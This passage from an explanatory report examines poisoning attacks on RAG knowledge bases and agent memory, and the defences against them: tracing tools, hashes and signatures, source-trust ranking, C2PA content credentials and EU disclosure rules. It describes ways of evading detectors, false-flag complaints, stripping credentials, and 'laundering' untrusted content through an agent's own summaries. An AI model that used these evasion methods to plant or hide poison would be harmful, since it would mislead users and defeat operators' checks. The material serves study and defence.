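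To evade detection, an attacker has to lower a text's score without making it useless as poison. Zhang and colleagues tried adding genuine material on the same subject, poison meant for another question, or characters chosen to lower two of the three measures. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed essentially none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the genuine ones. They also tried splitting an attack between two texts, neither of which causes the wrong answer alone. At most 2% went undetected, because both texts still closely matched the question.

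These results are impressive, but the team that built RAGOrigin also designed the attacks on it. RAGForensics had looked almost as robust until its developers tried a different kind of attack. The main tests of RAGOrigin also planted five texts for each question, so it is unclear how well it would handle an attack like CorruptRAG, which needs only one.

Sorting texts into two groups always produces a higher group, even if nobody has planted anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model and there is no reason to search the knowledge base. This check correctly identified 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. It wouldn't help if the error came from a legitimate but outdated page, because the model wouldn't make the mistake without that page.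 A falsehood planted in the training data would look like an ordinary model error.

### Raising an alarm before the answer

In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for a complaint. Their system, TRACE, examines the retrieved passages before the model answers. It calculates how much a small change to each token would affect the probability that the model begins with a stock phrase that introduces an answer. It then looks for influential words that recur in several passages and repeats the test with those words as the target. If influential words also recur in the second test, it raises an alarm.

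TRACE uses the fact that all the planted texts in a PoisonedRAG attack support the same false answer. It identified that answer about 90% of the time on two datasets and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took about one second per question, compared with nine for RAGForensics.

Genuine passages also repeat the same answer when they agree. At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate rose to 39% when Chen and colleagues selected 17 clean questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. That figure comes from only 51 tests, but it suggests a problem, since users would hope for good sources to agree.

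A false-alarm rate of 13% is high when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, then 100,000 questions would include 100 attacks, and TRACE would catch 88 of them. It would also raise about 13,100 false alarms, or roughly 150 for every attack it caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a first screen, followed by a more careful check. A stricter setting lowers the false-alarm rate to 8% but misses more attacks.

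Chen and colleagues evaluated TRACE on PoisonedRAG, which wasn't designed to evade it. They acknowledge that a single planted document, or several that word the false answer differently, may escape detection. They think an attacker who plants fewer texts also has less chance of success. CorruptRAG is a strong counterexample, because it usually succeeded with one text per question.

### Complaints, access and the truth of the passage

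RAGForensics and RAGOrigin can't begin until someone notices that an answer is wrong and reports it. Readers seldom check answers, so a falsehood could stay in a knowledge base longer if it causes fewer complaints. The operator also has to trust the person complaining. The bottling firm could report "the water is unsafe" as a mistake. RAGForensics would then look for passages that support that answer, find the council's genuine warning and remove it. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person review what the system flags. That seems manageable for a company wiki, but an assistant with millions of users may get more complaints than anyone can read.

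Most of these methods are also unavailable to outsiders. Influence functions require the model's weights and its training data, and TRACE requires the weights. ContextCite requires less, but whoever runs it must still be able to control which passages the model reads and obtain the probability of a given answer. Someone using a consumer chatbot can do neither, and often can't see every page the assistant retrieved. A journalist who suspects an assistant has absorbed a planted story can usually do little more than search the web for similar wording and ask the company to investigate.

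The company's own investigation would identify the text that caused an answer, whether or not that text is false. If the assistant correctly says that the water is unsafe, the council's warning should get the highest score. If it wrongly says "safe", the passage responsible might be the firm's fake report, a council page from before the water became contaminated, or a blog whose author believed the report and copied it. All three would support the wrong answer, and deleting them would correct it. But only the fake report is poison, so an operator deciding whether to block a passage's publisher has to find out who wrote the passage and when.

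## Records of where data came from

Finding out who wrote a passage, and when, is much easier if someone recorded those details before a bad answer appeared, either when the author published the passage or when the system took it in. The record also has to be hard to fake, so publishers use hashes and digital signatures.

### How hashing and signing work

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash.

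A hash posted beside a file is weak protection, because someone who breaks into the website can replace both. A signature is much harder to replace. Suppose the council at Aldermoor wants to sign its notice that the spring is unsafe.

1. The council's software calculates the hash of the notice.
2. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the council has. The result is the signature.
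3. The council publishes the notice with the signature and a certificate, in which an outside company vouches that a matching public key belongs to the council.
4. Anyone who downloads the notice calculates its hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check fails, the notice or the signature has changed.

RSA, a widely used method, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the notice's hash is 4. Dividing 4⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. A reader checks it by dividing 16³ by 33, which again leaves 4. If the bottling firm changes "unsafe" to "safe", the notice will have a new hash, say 9, but the signature will still give 4. To forge a new signature, the firm would need the private key, which it could work out by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of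 more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time.

A failed check doesn't show what changed or why. The council may have corrected a spelling mistake and forgotten to sign the new version.

### Fixed copies of datasets

A publisher can cover a dataset of a million files with one signature by listing the hash of every file and signing the list. Developers can then specify exactly which version they used. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) does something similar for the public datasets in a security test, identifying one collection by its revision code, 4f61ecb, so that anyone who repeats the test can fetch the same revision.

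Published hashes reveal when pictures on lapsed domains have been swapped, but strict checking also rejects pictures that a website has only recompressed. Hashes can't detect poison that was already there when the publisher computed them. If a copy of Wikipedia includes a vandalised article, every later download with the same vandalism will match the hash.

A hash also doesn't identify who wrote the data or the terms on which they released it. People have to record those details separately, and the records are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit in which legal and AI experts traced the origins and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 collections. The experts picked datasets that many people used, yet popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and error rates were above 50%. A wrong licence won't make a chatbot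 give false answers, but a developer who can't establish who made a dataset will struggle to find out who could have tampered with it.

### Admitting and ranking documents by origin

An operator can record where each document came from when it enters a knowledge base, then refuse documents from some sources or rank them lower. Few researchers have tested this. In their survey of RAG security, Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that begin with planted content but only four defences that work mainly at that stage. Two are the tracing tools RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which are used after the system has given a wrong answer. The other two are D-RAG, which spreads control over provenance and access among several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches cryptographic records to the path from evidence to answer.

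*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests a simple form of ranking by origin. Each type of source gets a trust score set by hand, such as 0.90 for government pages and 0.50 for blogs, which is multiplied by the passage's similarity to the question. A blog passage with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 0.40 and ranks below a government passage with a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.45.

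The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them planted. The share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. Planted documents supplied 14 of the 50 retrieved passages, down from 16, but they supplied more than before on two questions. The test was also easy because the researchers had truthfully labelled the planted documents as AI-written or user-written. Planted documents with falsely respectable labels were harder to suppress.

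Karunanidhi's test is larger and more revealing. It concerns Aegis, memory software for AI agents that Karunanidhi's own company makes. Aegis labels each stored note by the channel it came through. The user's own chats count as trusted, with a score of 0.7, while web pages and the output of other tools count as untrusted and score 0. Leaving aside some smaller terms, it ranks notes by

score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × trust

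Karunanidhi planted three plainly worded false conversations for each of 120 questions, which made up 1.2% of everything in memory. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that was good at catching hidden instructions rejected none of the 360 planted conversations.

Ranking by origin didn't help either at the software's original settings, with w₁ at 0.60 and w₂ at 0.15. The planted notes scored about 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence on similarity to the questions. Suppose a trusted note has a similarity of 0.5 and a planted one 0.82. The trusted note scores 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405, and the planted note ranks higher with 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492.

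Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 reverses the result, to 0.470 against 0.369. But an untrusted note that matches the question perfectly then scores only 0.45, so it ranks below a trusted note that half matches. A memory full of related conversations nearly always contains such a note. Karunanidhi tested the effect when some of the untrusted material is harmless or true.

| What the memory contained | Accuracy, ignoring origin | Accuracy, with the higher weight on origin |
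|---|---|---|
| Poison marked untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Poison and many harmless notes, all marked untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No poison, but the true evidence marked untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% makes the ranking look better than it is, because the ranking also removed harmless notes that were only a distraction. In the last row, the system didn't retrieve the evidence for any question. It mostly answered that it didn't know, which is better than repeating a falsehood but not very useful. A web search assistant would have this problem constantly if it treated the whole web as one untrusted channel.

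### Content credentials for pictures, video and sound

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to media files. The records come in a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that signs its own photos, and image generators now attach manifests too.

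*Content ARCs* (2025) notes that a hash of the file is the only statement every manifest must contain. If an editor combines two signed photos, the new manifest can include the manifests of both originals, so a reader can trace the picture back to each camera.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, looked for ways around the standard and found several. The cryptography itself is sound, but the rules for using it leave gaps:

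- The hash can skip parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location data out of the protected part, for privacy, so the team could move a photo to a false location without breaking the signature.
- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Checking software doesn't have to look for cancelled certificates. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon cancelled the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checker still called the signature valid. Another called it invalid, but neither mentioned the cancellation.
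- Certificates expire. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That advice seems right for the versions they tested. A later version, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

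### Whether the records survive an upload

Most people see a picture after a social media platform has processed it. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight platforms, and all eight removed the credential, according to an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

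Platforms can also read a credential and display their own label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that September, which used 17 files from ten AI tools.

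| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Uploads labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% of images | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About 33% | 10 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram does seem to have improved. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. But both tests used untouched files, and someone who wants to deceive people can remove the credential before uploading. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes in posts about subjects such as war and elections, and platforms had labelled only 14 of them.

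They also downloaded their test posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original records. Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect the signals that survived. Some of these signals are watermarks, which change the picture itself and don't depend on data stored beside it.

Some of the missed labels result from platforms supporting different metadata formats or versions. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram seemed to read an older kind of metadata but not C2PA's, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the version of C2PA that Google used.

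A missing credential is therefore no evidence of whether a picture is fake or genuine. Records for text are at an earlier stage. The US government guidance *Content Credentials* (2025) states that credentials can cover text as well as media, but according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, OpenAI still describes text as a future extension of its own system.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 for models that were already on the market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI has since published one for GPT-6 Astra.

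Developers may now find the duty harder to ignore. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's new powers took effect on schedule.

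The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a summary to cover public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and how the developer removed illegal content. For scraped text, developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Private datasets that aren't publicly known need only a general description, to protect trade secrets.

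This is enough for a newspaper to learn that a developer scraped its site heavily, but it is of little use for finding poison. The list gives domains, not pages, so it wouldn't show a planted comment on a popular site, and a small site about Aldermoor would probably fall outside the top 10%. The template also doesn't require hashes, so an outsider can't check which version of a page the developer used.

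A separate rule in the Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. It took effect on August 2, 2026, and Gao reports that systems already on the market had until December 2. Professional users, but not private individuals, must also disclose deepfakes. The marks show that AI generated a text or picture, which is a poor guide to whether it is poison, because a person can type a false laboratory report by hand and a council can use a chatbot to draft an accurate warning.

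Official security advice goes further than the law on integrity. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track where their data came from, check hashes when they store or move it, and sign each authorised revision with signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The advice is voluntary, but a company that followed it could detect whether anyone had altered its training data or wiki after approval.

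### A perfect record of a false article

Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish provenance, which concerns a file's history, from authenticity, which concerns such things as whether the file truthfully represents real events. Suppose a Russian state news site had signed its story that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. The hash would match, the certificate would be genuine and the date would be right, but the story would be false because Ukraine still held the village. The signature might even make the story more persuasive if readers took it as a sign of accuracy.

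Records do prevent two other kinds of deception. An outsider who alters the council's notice breaks its signature. An impostor can't sign as someone else without stealing a key, so a fake video in the style of *Le Point* would lack the magazine's signature. That only helps if the magazine normally signs its videos and the assistant rejects unsigned videos attributed to it.

Records are also useful after a source turns out to be bad. A company that buys documents from a supplier can store the supplier's name, the date and a hash with each one. If the supplier's laboratory reports prove to be fake, the company can find and delete them all in minutes, and refuse the supplier's next delivery. If the reports were used to train a model, the company could use the record to identify which training runs included them, although deleting the files wouldn't remove their effect on the model.

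Recall works less well once a claim has spread, as the test of Claude with an exclusion list suggested. A reworded copy has a new hash and a new publisher. Assistants can also lose track of where a claim came from. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck on "laundering", in which an agent summarises an untrusted page and then trusts the summary because the agent wrote it. To prevent this, the software has to record the page's origin when it first reads the page and keep that record attached to everything derived from it.

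### Who decides which origins count

Someone has to decide which certificates to accept. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* lists the members of C2PA's steering committee as Adobe, the BBC, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). Several of these companies make AI models or run the platforms that strip credentials. C2PA also runs the product certification programme, which Golaszewski and colleagues criticise for relying largely on what companies report about themselves.

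However, a certificate only establishes identity. The assistant's operator decides how much to trust each identity, and broad categories don't settle the hard cases. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scores, Sputnik could count as a government source at 0.90 or as established news at 0.75, both well above a careful blogger at 0.50. An operator could score each publisher separately, but would then be making political judgements about thousands of outlets, mostly out of public view.

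Small publishers would have the most trouble keeping up. In Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*, an engineer at a North American newsroom described problems at every step of adopting C2PA. The newsroom's photo software stripped the manifests until the vendor fixed it, and then the newsroom's publishing system removed them. A village council is unlikely to have an engineer to assign to this. Another news organisation declined to take part because it thought its name was already a credential, but unknown publishers can't rely on their names.

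Anonymous writers face a harder choice, since they may need to avoid a signature that proves who they are. C2PA (2025) describes its standard as voluntary and lists privacy among its aims, but this does little to help these writers if assistants stop reading unsigned pages. For example, an employee of the bottling firm might post on a forum, under a false name, that the Aldermoor water failed its tests. An assistant that gives heavy weight to origin might never retrieve the post, but retrieve the firm's signed report every time.

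Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved passages may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores. If an assistant read ten passages and reserved two places for unsigned ones, the employee's post could still get in, and planted pages could never fill the other eight. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this. The firm could still take both places by publishing unsigned pages written to match the question closely.
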